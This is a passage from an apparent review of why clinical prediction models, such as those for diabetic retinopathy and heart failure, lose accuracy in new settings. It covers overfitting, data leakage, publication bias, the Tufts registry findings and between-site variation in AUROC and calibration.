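The records differed in ways that illness alone cannot explain. At the test hospitals, 65% of patients had a diagnosis of high blood pressure, but only one patient in 1,856 had a recorded prescription for a beta blocker, a common treatment for it, compared with 27% at the first hospital. Statins appeared in the records of 56% of patients at the first hospital and 24% at the test hospitals. The test data had no insulin prescriptions. The paper lists insulin for 35% of patients at the first hospital, but every number in that row is identical to the row for another class of diabetes drug, so one of the two is probably a copying error.

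The model relied most on a diagnosis of abnormal blood fats. At the first hospital, 36% of the people who developed retinopathy had this diagnosis, compared with 64% of those who did not. Abnormal blood fats are unlikely to protect the eyes, and the two groups used statins, which treat the condition, about equally often. The difference probably reflects how doctors filled in the records more than the patients' health. At the test hospitals, the shares were 42% and 55%, so the model's main predictor was weaker there.

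The share of flagged patients who had retinopathy was higher at the test hospitals (12.9%) than at the first (6.5%), but only because the disease was three times as common in the test data. The model missed a larger share of cases there and raised false alarms for a larger share of patients without retinopathy.

### Sight-threatening disease in London, Wales and India

Some models predict only the stages that need a specialist. Nugawela, Gurudas and colleagues (2022) used general practice records from east London to predict advanced retinopathy or damage to the macula within three years (*Development and validation of predictive risk models for sight threatening diabetic retinopathy*). Of 40,334 people with type 2 diabetes, 1,427 developed either condition. The team wanted tools for countries without national screening, so they built three models that need progressively less information.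 They tested all three on 102,672 people in Wales and 17,509 patients of a diabetes hospital in Chennai, India.

| Inputs | C-statistic, London | C-statistic, Wales | C-statistic, Chennai | Observed ÷ expected cases, Wales | Observed ÷ expected cases, Chennai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, years with diabetes, diabetes drugs, HbA1c, earlier mild retinopathy | 0.832 | 0.775 | 0.823 | 1.15 | 0.43 |
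| The same without earlier retinopathy | 0.795 | 0.707 | 0.742 | 1.22 | 0.43 |
| The same without earlier retinopathy or HbA1c | 0.778 | 0.685 | 0.713 | 1.22 | 0.53 |

The fullest model ranked patients almost as well in Chennai as in London. But one of its inputs is whether the patient has had mild retinopathy before, which only an earlier eye examination can show. For a patient who has never had an eye examination, a clinic would have to use one of the other two models, which lost more accuracy in both places. The London figures come from the same people the team used to build the models, so overfitting may account for some of the fall in accuracy, but with 1,427 cases and so few inputs, it is unlikely to account for much.

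The predicted risks were far less accurate than the ranking. In Wales, the models predicted slightly too few cases, but in Chennai the fullest model predicted more than twice as many as occurred. Patients in Chennai had seemed at higher risk, since 43% had had diabetes for over ten years and 32% were on insulin, compared with 14% and 10% in London. The specialist hospital in Chennai sees its patients every three to six months, which may have prevented some of the expected cases. The outcome definition may also have contributed. Nugawela and colleagues note that one of the English grades they counted as sight-threatening includes some milder cases than its international equivalent. After the team reset the average predicted risk in each place, the ratios between predicted and observed cases were 1.01 to 1.03, a result this adjustment almost guarantees.

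Older models had the narrower purpose of deciding how long a patient could safely wait before the next screening. The most widely tested one came from a Danish database of 5,199 patients and recommends an interval of 6 to 60 months. *Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Prediction Algorithm* (2024) lists outside tests of this model with AUROCs of 0.74 in Spain, 0.83 in the Netherlands and 0.833 in Britain. The Spanish figure is imprecise because only about 16 of the 508 patients developed sight-threatening disease. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, it is compatible with anything from 0.60 to 0.88, so it is weak evidence that the model works less well in Spain.

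### Patients already under hospital care

The British progression model, DRPTVL-UK, estimates the risk that a patient will need treatment or lose a substantial amount of sight within two years. Haider and colleagues built it from the general practice records of 13,691 people whose retinopathy was serious enough for referral. The model uses the stage of retinopathy, HbA1c, kidney function, cholesterol, systolic blood pressure, and whether the patient takes insulin or statins. Its C-statistic was 0.74, and internal validation suggested that overfitting had inflated it by only 0.004.

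The team tested the model on hospital patients because hospital eye clinics are its intended users. The study's ISRCTN registry entry, *Diabetic retinopathy (a complication of diabetes that affects the eyes)* (2023), gives December 2024 as the completion date and lists no journal article with the results. The team posted a results document on ISRCTN covering 967 patients in Sunderland, 936 in Surrey and Sussex, and 6,115 in Glasgow. The team had also planned to include a hospital trust in Birmingham, chosen for its ethnic and social diversity, but the document has no results from there.

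The C-statistic was 0.69 in Sunderland, 0.70 in Sussex and 0.55 in Glasgow, where the model was little better than guessing. The calibration slopes were 0.32, 0.87 and 0.18 respectively, so the predictions were much too extreme in Sunderland and Glasgow. A clinic would have done better treating every patient as high risk, or none of them, than using the model.

In Glasgow, three-quarters of the patients were at the same stage, with damage to the macula but at most mild retinopathy elsewhere, so stage was of little use for ranking patients. Only 5% had proliferative disease, compared with 26% in the development data.

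The outcome may also have differed, because it includes the start of treatment, which depends on a doctor's decision as well as on the patient's eyes. Within two years, 37% of patients in Sunderland had the outcome, 22% in Sussex and 9% in Glasgow. The rate in the development data was also 9%, but that data went back to 2004, and the team notes that treatment changed as eye injections became common. Missing data also made the test harder. In Sunderland, the team had to estimate blood pressure for the 69% of patients who had none on record.

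The team then updated the model separately for each hospital service, re-estimating all the weights and adding visual acuity (how well the patient can read an eye chart), which the general practice data lacked. They also tested each new version on the other two services. The table gives the C-statistic, with the calibration slope in brackets.

| Version of the model | Tested in Sunderland | Tested in Sussex | Tested in Glasgow |
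|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 (0.32) | 0.70 (0.87) | 0.55 (0.18) |
| Updated in Sunderland | 0.71 (0.91) | 0.68 (1.00) | 0.55 (0.53) |
| Updated in Sussex | 0.66 (0.43) | 0.77 (0.90) | 0.66 (0.54) |
| Updated in Glasgow | 0.63 (0.48) | 0.73 (1.18) | 0.67 (1.00) |

Each service's own version predicted better than the original. These are internal results, though, and do not show how much of the gain came from the new weights and how much from visual acuity.

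The document concludes that a model updated in one service did not perform well in the others. This is mostly right for the size of the predicted risks, since four of the six calibration slopes in a different service were between 0.43 and 0.54, but it is too pessimistic about ranking. The Sussex version ranked Glasgow's patients almost as well as Glasgow's own version did, and the Glasgow version did better in Sussex than the original had. Sunderland was the exception. Its version ranked patients elsewhere no better than the original did, and the other two versions ranked Sunderland's patients worse than the original did. Sunderland also had the most missing blood pressure, cholesterol and kidney results, which may partly explain this.

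It is unclear whether the updated versions would help a clinic. According to the longer document, their net benefit was higher at all thresholds than that of treating every patient, or no patient, as high risk. According to a one-page summary, also on ISRCTN, it was lower.

### What counts as "external"

The smallest fall in accuracy in a retinopathy study came from a test within a single health service. Ogunyemi and colleagues trained and tested their models on 40,631 patients whom Los Angeles County's health service had examined from 2015 to 2017. Their "external validation set" was 9,300 other patients of the same service, seen in 2018. The AUROC of the best model, a neural network, fell from 0.806 to 0.80. The test covered a later period, but the hospitals, record software and screening programme were the same. The team appropriately claims only that the result bodes well for new patients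 within the county's service.

Even there, the share of patients with retinopathy differed between the groups. It was 31% in the earlier group, and the accuracy figures for 2018 imply about 22% in the later one. The team had excluded anyone already in the earlier data, which probably lowered the share because patients with retinopathy return more often than others. Everyone in both groups had had an eye examination, but the model is meant for people who have not had one.

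AJMC's *Clinical Data Predicts Risk of Progression to Proliferative Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025) reports on 7,739 patients of the University of California's hospitals, 9.3% of whom progressed to proliferative disease. The researchers held back patients from a different site for the external test. The C-statistic was between 0.73 and 0.75 in both the internal and the external test. That is encouraging, but all the sites belong to one university system and feed the same data warehouse, so the result does not show how the models would do on records that another organisation had collected and coded.

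A test that uses several hospitals is not necessarily external. Jo, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term prediction models for vision-threatening diabetic retinopathy using medical features*, used data from six South Korean hospitals that share one record system. They pooled the patients and set aside 20% for testing, so the training and test data came from the same hospitals. They call the study "multicenter" and do not claim external validation, but a reader could easily confuse the two.

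Jo and colleagues included only patients with ten years of follow-up, about two-thirds of whom had developed vision-threatening disease. Their preferred model was right for 70% of the test patients, only slightly better than the roughly 67% it would have scored by predicting the disease for everybody. Its specificity, the share of unaffected patients it correctly cleared, was about 17%, as implied by the other figures in the same row of results. The paper wrongly gives the specificity as 66%, which matches a different measure, the share of the model's all-clears that were correct.

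Large studies need external validation too. *Development and Validation of a Diabetic Retinopathy Risk Stratification Algorithm* (2023) covered 276,794 members of the American health organisation Kaiser Permanente, many more patients than any of the record-based studies above. It reports AUROCs of 0.86 for proliferative retinopathy, 0.78 for any retinopathy that needs referral and 0.76 for swelling of the macula. A simpler formula with nine inputs scored 0.82, 0.75 and 0.73. All the patients had a clear eye examination at the start, and routine screening detected the later cases, so the outcome is more reliable than a code that depends on who happened to see an eye doctor. But the researchers validated the models only internally, in northern California. The narrow confidence interval for proliferative retinopathy, 0.86 to 0.87, applies to patients like these and doesn't show how far accuracy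 would fall elsewhere.

In *A three-parameter online nomogram for diabetic retinopathy risk in primary care*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a score on 1,215 patients in Shenzhen, China, and tested it on a separate group of 329. Using a separate group is closer to proper external validation, but with so few patients, even a large fall in accuracy could be hard to tell from chance.

### Programs that read retinal photographs

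Programs that read retinal photographs have better evidence than models that use health records, because a photograph shows the disease itself, while a record mostly contains risk factors for it. They do not depend on which drugs or blood tests a hospital records, though the camera and picture quality can affect them. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) compared seven programs on photographs from US Veterans Affairs hospitals in Seattle and Atlanta. HealthDay (2021) reported that the test covered 311,604 images from 23,724 veterans, and that sensitivity, the share of affected patients whom a program flagged, ranged from 51% to 86%. The programs therefore differed greatly, but because these figures combine the two hospitals, they do not show whether any one program did better in Seattle or Atlanta.

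The programs in the latest large English evaluation were more sensitive. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, November 2025) reported on eight programs that had read 1.2 million images from the North East London screening programme. The programs flagged 83.7% to 98.7% of cases that needed referral and at least 95.8% of proliferative cases, but also 4.3% to 61.4% of people with no retinopathy. Because every image came from one screening programme, the study cannot show whether the software's accuracy varies by site. The team compared two sites only for human graders, who correctly marked active proliferative disease for referral in 96.3% of cases in North East London and 96.7% in South East London. Some programs' sensitivity clearly differed by age. When images too poor to grade were left out, one program,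 MONA, found 90% of the cases needing referral among people under 30 but 76% among those aged 75 and over, so its overall sensitivity would probably be lower in an area with older patients.

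## The view that falls in accuracy come from faults in building and testing

A model can seem to lose accuracy at a second hospital because its developers overstated its accuracy at the first. A group of statisticians and epidemiologists, including Gary Collins, Richard Riley and Karel Moons, has long argued that this happens often. Members of the group set out the case in a three-part series in the BMJ in January 2024. In the first part, Collins and colleagues covered how to evaluate a model from its development onwards. In the second, Riley and colleagues explained how to run an external validation. In the third, *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) explained how many patients a validation needs. They point out that accuracy often drops even in new patients from the same population, where differences between health systems cannot be the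 cause.

### Too few cases for too many predictors

Developers estimate a model's weights from the patients they have, and every estimate contains some chance error. The model reflects chance more when fewer of those patients got the disease and when the developers tried more inputs.

Collins and colleagues showed this with 20,207 injured patients from a clinical trial, 3,089 of whom died in hospital within 28 days. They predicted death from four real inputs (age, sex, blood pressure and a coma score) and ten inputs of random noise. A model built on all the patients had an AUROC of 0.815. The team drew 500 samples at each of several sizes, from 200 to 10,000 patients, rebuilt the model on each sample and measured its AUROC on the same sample. In small samples, the AUROC was usually well above 0.815 and ranged from 0.7 to almost 1. In very large samples, the excess was negligible.

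For decades, developers relied on a rule that ten cases per weight were enough. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2020), in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*, replaced it with a set of calculations. The one that limits overfitting is:

n = P / [(S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S)]

Here n is the number of patients and P is the number of weights the developers consider, including those they later drop. S is the target calibration slope, usually 0.9. R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that they expect the model to explain, and its maximum is well below 1 when the disease is rare. For a model of pre-eclampsia (dangerously high blood pressure in pregnancy) with 30 weights, n was 5,249 women, including 263 cases, or about nine cases per weight. A model of repeat blood clots, also with 30 weights, needed 23 cases per weight, so no single ratio suits both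 models.

Recent studies can still have far fewer patients than they need. In *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure*, Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried 31 inputs on 572 patients in Vietnam, 53 of whom died. That is 1.7 deaths per input, which the team acknowledges is too few. Under the same assumption about R² as in the pre-eclampsia example, the formula gives a minimum of about 3,900 patients and 360 deaths. If the inputs explained twice as much of the variation in outcomes, the team would still have needed about 1,900 patients and 170 deaths.

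These figures are for ordinary regression. Riley and colleagues cited evidence in 2020 that machine-learning methods such as random forests, which combine many decision trees, could need more than ten times as many cases per input. *A general sample size framework for developing or updating a predictive algorithm* (Riley, Whittle and colleagues, 2026) uses simulation to find the number needed for any method. It also separates two harms of a small sample. Suppose the best possible model with certain inputs would have an AUROC of 0.80. A team with too few patients reports 0.84, but its model scores only 0.76 in new patients from the same population. The gap of 0.08 between the reported and real figures is optimism, which shows up as a fall when somebody tests the model again. The gap of 0.04 between the team's model and the best possible one is what Riley and colleagues call degradation, and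 it does not show up as a fall.

### How bootstrapping estimates the excess

Developers can estimate optimism without new patients. A bootstrap sample relates to the original data as those data relate to the whole population, so a model rebuilt on the bootstrap sample will look too good there by roughly as much as the original model does in the original data.

In this invented example, the original model has an AUROC of 0.84 in its own development data.

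| Bootstrap sample | AUROC in that sample | AUROC in the original data | Optimism | Calibration slope in the original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.76 |

The average optimism is 0.06, so the corrected AUROC is 0.84 − 0.06 = 0.78. The table uses only five bootstrap samples to keep it short, but Collins and colleagues recommend at least 500. In their experiment with the injured patients, bootstrapping gave an estimate closer to the true value than setting aside 30% of the patients for testing, which left too few patients in both the building and testing groups.

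The last column shows why a calibration slope below 1 is the usual sign of overfitting. An overfitted model's predictions differ between patients partly because of real differences in risk and partly because of chance patterns in the development data. Those chance patterns do not predict risk in new patients. If the real differences have a variance of 1 on the log-odds scale and chance adds another 0.32, the slope will be about 1/1.32, or 0.76. Where the typical risk is 10%, a patient with a predicted risk of 40% would then have a true risk of about 30%, and one with a predicted risk of 2% would have a true risk of about 3%.

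Developers can correct this by multiplying all the weights by 0.76 and resetting the average risk, which leaves the ranking of patients unchanged. The correction is least reliable for models built on small samples, which need it most, because a small sample gives a poor estimate of how much to shrink the weights.

### Choosing the best of many models

Bootstrapping accounts for a choice between models or inputs only if the developers repeat that choice in every bootstrap sample. Developers often try several methods, compare them on one set of patients and report the best result. Suppose six models all have a true AUROC of 0.80, and a team compares them on 143 patients, of whom 13 die. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, each result has a standard error of almost 0.08. The errors will be correlated because all six models are tested on the same patients. With a correlation of 0.5, the best of the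 six results would average about 0.87.

Those patient numbers are from the test set of Hoang and colleagues, who compared six methods. The methods' AUROCs ranged from 0.694 to 0.846. To avoid choosing a method that had done well by chance, the team decided beforehand to take forward the one that did best in cross-validation on the training data. That was a random forest, which also did best in the test set. Its AUROC after correction for optimism was 0.81, no better than the 0.817 for an existing heart failure score in the test set.

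The study also shows that a fault in how a model is built can make its predicted risks too high even at the hospital that supplied its training data. To help the methods learn from so few deaths, the team added artificial deaths to the training data and gave deaths extra weight. As a result, all the models overestimated risk in other patients from that hospital.

### Information from after the prediction date

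Data leakage occurs when a model's inputs contain information that nobody would have at the moment of prediction. Developers can easily introduce it by accident when they work from completed records. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* (2024) describes a common example in which developers follow patients with sepsis only until it begins, but everyone else until discharge. Signs that a patient is about to go home then indicate that the patient did not develop sepsis.

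Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, measured how much a leak can add to reported accuracy. They predicted death in hospital for 180,640 patients in a public database using only the diagnosis codes from the same admission, which coders finalise after discharge. Three kinds of model had AUROCs between 0.971 and 0.976. The most influential codes included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. The team also reviewed 100 frequently cited studies that used this database or its predecessor. Of the 92 that predicted an outcome within the same admission, 37 (40%) used such codes as inputs, although the documentation of both databases warns against it.

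Chronic disease models predict further ahead, so the leak is usually less obvious. Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021), in *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, criticised a 2018 model that predicted new cases of high blood pressure within a year with an AUROC of 0.870. Five of its six most important inputs were drugs for high blood pressure. Many of the "new" cases were probably patients who already had the condition but had no code for it in their records. Heart failure models that use furosemide prescriptions carry a similar risk, because the prescribing doctor may already have suspected heart failure. Such a model could still help a practice complete its records, but its AUROC would be a poor measure of how well it predicts future disease.

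Leakage explains fewer of the published falls than these figures suggest. An external validation that uses completed records from another hospital will often contain the same leak, so the AUROC will stay high until a hospital runs the model on current patients.

### Which results reach print

White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, extracted 306,888 AUROC values from the abstracts of medical papers. They found too many values just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the usual thresholds for calling a model "good" or "excellent", and too few just below. A chart of the values should be smooth if researchers reported whatever they found. The team suspects that researchers reanalyse their data, for example with different cut-points or another random split, until the result crosses a threshold. The same pattern appeared in *PLOS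 ONE*, which does not select papers for impressive results, so editors' preferences are unlikely to be the whole cause.

White and colleagues think this accounts for some of the fall at external validation, but their chart cannot show how much. Raising a result from 0.79 to 0.81 would produce the pattern but add only 0.02, while raising one from 0.70 to 0.85 might not be visible there.

More recent evidence is also ambiguous. *Early warning of postoperative recurrence in trigeminal neuralgia* (2026), a review of models for a facial pain disorder, found far fewer low AUROCs than expected and attributed this to publication bias or a small-study effect. Overfitting could also explain it, because the AUROCs were measured on the models' own training data, where small studies tend to overestimate accuracy.

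Collins and colleagues suspect that unfavourable external validations also go unpublished, since developers have little reason to publicise them and journals prefer new models. If so, the average published fall in accuracy is smaller than the true average.

### What the Tufts registry found

The largest body of evidence on these faults is a registry of cardiovascular models at Tufts Medical Center in Boston. It covers 1,382 models published from 1990 to March 2015, and the team searched for external validations up to March 2017. The project's final report, *Using Different Data Sets to Test How Well Clinical Prediction Models Work*, found that 807 of the models (58%) had never been externally validated, and 86% had no published external results on calibration.

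The median AUROC in the external tests was 0.73. The team measured each fall as a share of the model's original advantage over guessing:

percentage change = (external AUROC − original AUROC) / (original AUROC − 0.5) × 100

The median change was −11.1%, which would take a model from 0.80 to 0.77. In a quarter of the tests the model lost more than 32%, but in 19% it did at least as well as before. On this scale, FIND-HF lost 22% in the second British database and under 1% in the United States, and the retinopathy model from Seoul lost 33%.

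Venema, Wessler and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale validation of the prediction model risk of bias assessment Tool (PROBAST)*, checked 556 of the registry's models to find out whether better-built models lost less accuracy. PROBAST has 20 questions about how a team built its model. Experts including Moons developed it and have since updated it as PROBAST+AI. The Tufts team reduced the questions to six, which cover how the developers assessed the outcome, whether they had enough cases, how they handled continuous measurements and missing data, whether they picked inputs by testing them one at a time, and whether they corrected for overfitting. A single failure put a model at high risk of bias. By this standard, 527 models (95%) were at high risk and only 20 at low risk.

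| External tests | Median change, low-risk models | Median change, high-risk models |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.9% (28 tests) | −11.7% (1,113 tests) |
| In patients similar to the original ones | −1.4% (20 tests) | −8.8% (599 tests) |
| In clearly different patients | +4.2% (6 tests) | −17.4% (423 tests) |

After the team adjusted for patient similarity, study size and other features, the low-risk models still did better by 16.8 percentage points (confidence interval 6.1 to 27.6). That is a difference in AUROC of 0.02 for a model with an original AUROC of 0.60, and 0.07 for one with 0.90. Among the high-risk models, those with fewer failures generally lost less accuracy.

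This is good evidence that faults matter, but it probably overstates how much better the low-risk models were. Developers who correct for optimism before publishing report lower accuracy to begin with, so their models lose less even if they rank new patients no better than other models do. The low-risk group is also tiny, and six tests in clearly different patients cannot show that good models keep their accuracy in new settings. The risk ratings are not very dependable either. *Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias* (2023), which drew on 139 systematic reviews, found that different raters often disagreed when they applied PROBAST. It also found that a high risk of bias had stayed about as common over the years. In 2025, *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* still described datasets for predictive AI as often too small.

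Another comparison in the registry points to a smaller role for building faults. The median loss was 3.7% when teams tested their models on a part of their own dataset from a later period or another place, and 17.2% in clearly different patients. If the 3.7% mostly reflects optimism, faults would account for about a fifth of the larger loss. That share may be too low, since developers often ran the tests on their own data themselves and had an interest in good results.

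The Tufts team also ran 158 tests of its own, using patients from clinical trials. Ten models for chronic heart failure had a median calibration slope of 0.46, which is consistent with severe overfitting, and 14 models for acute heart failure had a median of 0.87. The acute models built on the fewest patients tended to lose the most accuracy. After the team adjusted for the narrower range of patients in trials, however, the loss across all the diseases was 11% where the patients resembled those used to build the model and 33% where they did not. Because a model is equally overfitted in every test, overfitting cannot explain this threefold difference unless the models in the two groups differed greatly in quality.

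### Large, careful studies that still lost accuracy

FIND-HF's results are the hardest to explain by faults in building and testing. Its developers had 37,094 cases for eight inputs, so overfitting was negligible. Yet it ranked people less well in another British database, and its predicted risks were much too low in Japan. Similarly, overfitting had barely inflated the reported accuracy of the British model of retinopathy progression, but the model did little better than guessing in Glasgow.

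Overfitting makes predictions too extreme but leaves their average about right, so it explains errors in average risk particularly poorly. It cannot explain the London retinopathy model's large overestimates in Chennai.

Methodologists can reply that tests have faults too. For example, missing inputs reduced the accuracy of the Seattle and MAGGIC scores in Chicago, and leftover age matching may have lowered FIND-HF's AUROC in the second British database. These are reasonable objections to particular results, but they do not explain all the losses in accuracy.

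Collins and colleagues expect performance to vary between places and periods even for a well-built model. They also suggest that immediate external validation may be unnecessary when the development dataset is large and representative and the internal validation is done properly. FIND-HF shows why representativeness matters, because its internal result was a good guide to its performance in patients like those in its development data, but not in patients in Japan.

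### What would settle how much these faults explain

Researchers could separate the causes by testing each model in three steps. They would correct the reported AUROC for optimism, then test the unchanged model on new patients from the original health system, and finally test it in other health systems. Any loss of accuracy in the first two steps would come from faults in building the model or from changes over time, which a prompt second test would keep small. Any further loss in the third step would come from differences in patients, care or records, or from the test itself. To catch leakage, the second step would have to use live records, with each input saved as it stood on the day of the prediction.

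A direct experiment is also possible. From one large database, a team could build many versions of the same model, some on a few hundred patients with the usual shortcuts and others on hundreds of thousands with none, and test them all in the same outside populations. The difference in accuracy between the versions would measure the effect of the faults, and any accuracy the best versions lost would need another explanation. SMART2-HF's developers took a small step in this direction by building its second version on the larger Swedish registry, but this changed the kind of patient as well as the number. A cleaner experiment would draw the small and large samples from the same group of patients, and the team would have to commit, before seeing any results, to publishing all of them.

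## The view that accuracy always varies between places

Some well-built models still lose accuracy in a new setting, as FIND-HF did between two British databases. In 2023, Van Calster and colleagues argued that this is to be expected, because patients, measurements and time periods differ, so accuracy must differ too. One external validation measures accuracy in only one setting, and in their view even dozens of good ones would not justify calling a model "validated".

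### Patients, measurements and periods

A study of ovarian cancer models at 17 centres in seven countries illustrates how much patients can differ between centres. At the nine largest centres, the average age ranged from 43 to 56. At specialist cancer centres, 26% of patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. Every model ranked patients better at the cancer centres (AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95) than at the others (0.85 to 0.93).

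Measurements can depend on who takes them. Among 2,407 other patients with ovarian tumours, about 20% of the variation in recorded use of hormonal therapy came from differences between the 40 clinicians who examined them. The clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy, and some asked more thoroughly than others. Accuracy can also depend on equipment and hospital routine. A program that detects hip fractures on X-rays had an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared fractured hips only with unfractured hips of similar patients, it fell to 0.67, and when they also matched the scanner and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52. Most of the program's apparent accuracy therefore came from information about the patient and the hospital's routine, which could be related to fractures differently in another hospital.

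Predictions can also become less accurate over time. Models of acute kidney injury built on 2003 admissions to US Veterans Affairs hospitals kept an AUROC of about 0.75 until 2012, but they increasingly overestimated risk as the injury became less common. Using a model can also make its predicted risks look too high, because doctors may treat the people it flags and prevent some of the illness.

Van Calster and colleagues also cite a model that predicts death from Covid-19, which researchers tested on 24 groups of hospital patients in 16 countries. The average C-statistic was 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval ran from 0.63 to 0.87. This is the range in which the result for a new place should fall 95% of the time, whereas a confidence interval shows only how precisely the average is known. Calibration varied far more. On average there were 0.65 deaths for every death predicted, with a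 prediction interval from 0.23 to 1.89.

If accuracy always varies between places, developers should use data from several places, standardise how each place measures the inputs, and consider adding the type of hospital as an input. Testers should also cover several places and report how much the results vary. A hospital should test a model locally before using it, then monitor it and update it when necessary. Van Calster and colleagues also question journals that require an external validation in every paper on a new model, because developers could report only the setting where their model did well.

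### The spread across 469 cardiovascular models

The argument does not include a figure for how much accuracy usually varies, but van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues estimated one in a 2024 preprint, *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model*. They analysed 469 cardiovascular models from the Tufts registry, with a total of 1,603 external validations. The journal version, *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models* (2025), has the same main results.

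A model's measured accuracy can differ between two places because the model ranks patients better in one of them, or by chance, because each test covers a limited number of patients. The between-place standard deviation, written τ (tau), measures only the real differences. It is the standard deviation in accuracy that would remain if every test had unlimited patients.

For most single models, τ is almost impossible to estimate. Of the 469 models, 239 had only one external validation and just 69 had five or more. Van Leeuwen and colleagues therefore estimated how τ is distributed across all the models. Its average was 0.055 on the AUROC scale. The prediction interval for a new place is then:

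average AUROC ± 1.96 × √(s² + τ²)

Here s is the standard error of the average. It shrinks as tests accumulate, but τ does not. Suppose a model has an average AUROC of 0.75 and τ is 0.055. Since 1.96 × 0.055 is 0.108, its AUROC at the next place could be anywhere from about 0.64 to 0.86, however many tests there have been.

The table applies the formula to tests large enough that chance error within each is negligible, so s is τ divided by the square root of the number of tests.

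| External validations so far, averaging 0.75 | 95% prediction interval for the next place |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 to 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.62 to 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.64 to 0.86 |
| Unlimited | 0.64 to 0.86 |

Most of the possible gain comes from the first few external validations. EuroSCORE, the heart surgery model, has 83 in the registry, enough to estimate its average AUROC very precisely, but the prediction interval for its AUROC at the next hospital is still wide.

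The usual statistical methods hide this variation when there are few tests. After a single test, they have to set τ to zero, so the interval reflects only the number of patients. Van Leeuwen and colleagues checked the methods by predicting the result of one test from the others and counting how often it fell inside the interval. With fewer than five tests, the usual intervals missed the result far too often. Intervals that assumed a τ of 0.055 contained close to 95% of the results, regardless of the number of tests.

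### CRUSADE: from 0.82 to 0.69

The CRUSADE score, which estimates the risk of major bleeding in people admitted with a common type of heart attack, shows that one good validation result can be misleading. Its first external validation, in Spain in 2010, gave an AUROC of 0.82 (confidence interval 0.77 to 0.87). A hospital could easily have taken 0.77 as the lowest AUROC it should expect.

Eight more tests had appeared by 2017, with AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.81. The average AUROC of all nine was 0.69, and its confidence interval (0.63 to 0.76) lay entirely below the first test's. Van Leeuwen and colleagues estimated a prediction interval of 0.50 to 0.89 for the AUROC in a tenth place, so the model could be anywhere from no better than chance to very good there.

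Their own method would have given a better but still insufficient warning in 2010. It can also account for the average AUROC of the registry's models, 0.73, which lowers the estimate when the first result is unusually high. Applied to the Spanish test alone, the registry's figures give an interval of roughly 0.64 to 0.92. Three of the eight later results were below that range, although chance could explain part of the shortfall in each. CRUSADE is an extreme case, because its τ of about 0.09 is well above the average.

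### Leaving out one practice at a time

Developers who have data from many places can measure how much a model's accuracy varies between them before they publish. In internal-external cross-validation, they build the model on all the practices or hospitals but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat until each has been left out once. They then pool the results with a method that separates real variation from chance. They build the final model on all the data.

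Takada, Nijman and colleagues (2021), in *Internal-external cross-validation helped to evaluate the generalizability of prediction models*, did this for heart failure, using the records of 871,687 people aged 55 or over in 225 English general practices. Heart failure developed in 43,987 of them, which is 5.0%, although the paper gives 5.5%. The team compared eight models. The simplest used age, sex, smoking and ethnicity, and others added deprivation, body mass index, creatinine (a blood test of kidney function) and cholesterol. The complex versions also allowed curved relationships and let the effect of one input depend on the value of another. The table shows five of the eight models, with prediction intervals for a new practice in brackets.

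| Model | Weights | C-statistic | Observed ÷ expected cases at five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four inputs, simple | 4 | 0.792 (0.741–0.835) | 0.96 (0.60–1.53) |
| Four inputs, complex | 14 | 0.793 (0.742–0.836) | 0.96 (0.56–1.67) |
| Eight inputs, simple | 8 | 0.808 (0.756–0.852) | 0.95 (0.64–1.41) |
| Eight inputs, complex | 66 | 0.806 (0.744–0.856) | 0.94 (0.57–1.53) |
| Eight inputs, complex, weights shrunk | 66 | 0.809 (0.754–0.854) | 0.95 (0.66–1.39) |

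The ranking stayed fairly stable. The team reports τ on the log-odds scale. Converted to AUROC, it is about 0.024 for the simple models, less than half the registry's average. A low value is expected because all the practices were in one country and contributed to one database, with the same definition of heart failure. The figure is weak evidence of how the models would perform in Japan.

The accuracy of predicted risks varied much more. With the simple eight-input model, the ratio of observed to predicted cases averaged 0.95, but a practice with 100 predicted cases over five years might see as few as 64 or as many as 141.

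Increasing the number of weights from 8 to 66 did not improve the C-statistic and, without shrinkage, made the ratio of observed to expected cases more variable. But that ratio varied slightly less for the complex model with shrunken weights than for any other model, so the results do not show that complex models always perform worse in new places. They show that complex models need shrinkage, and that the added complexity brought little benefit here. Takada and colleagues did not test neural networks or random forests. They also had to estimate body mass index, smoking, creatinine and cholesterol for 60% to 72% of people, and their method of doing so may have favoured the simple models. A second dataset, of stroke patients in 14 countries with few missing values, gave similar results.

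Other British data show variation of a similar size. In *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*, Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2016) report that the cardiovascular score QRISK2 had an average C-statistic of 0.83 across 364 general practices, with a prediction interval of 0.76 to 0.88 for a new practice. They also describe a model for blood clots in the leg whose average calibration across 12 studies was almost perfect, at 1.02 expected cases for each observed one, but whose prediction interval ran from 0.38 to 2.72.

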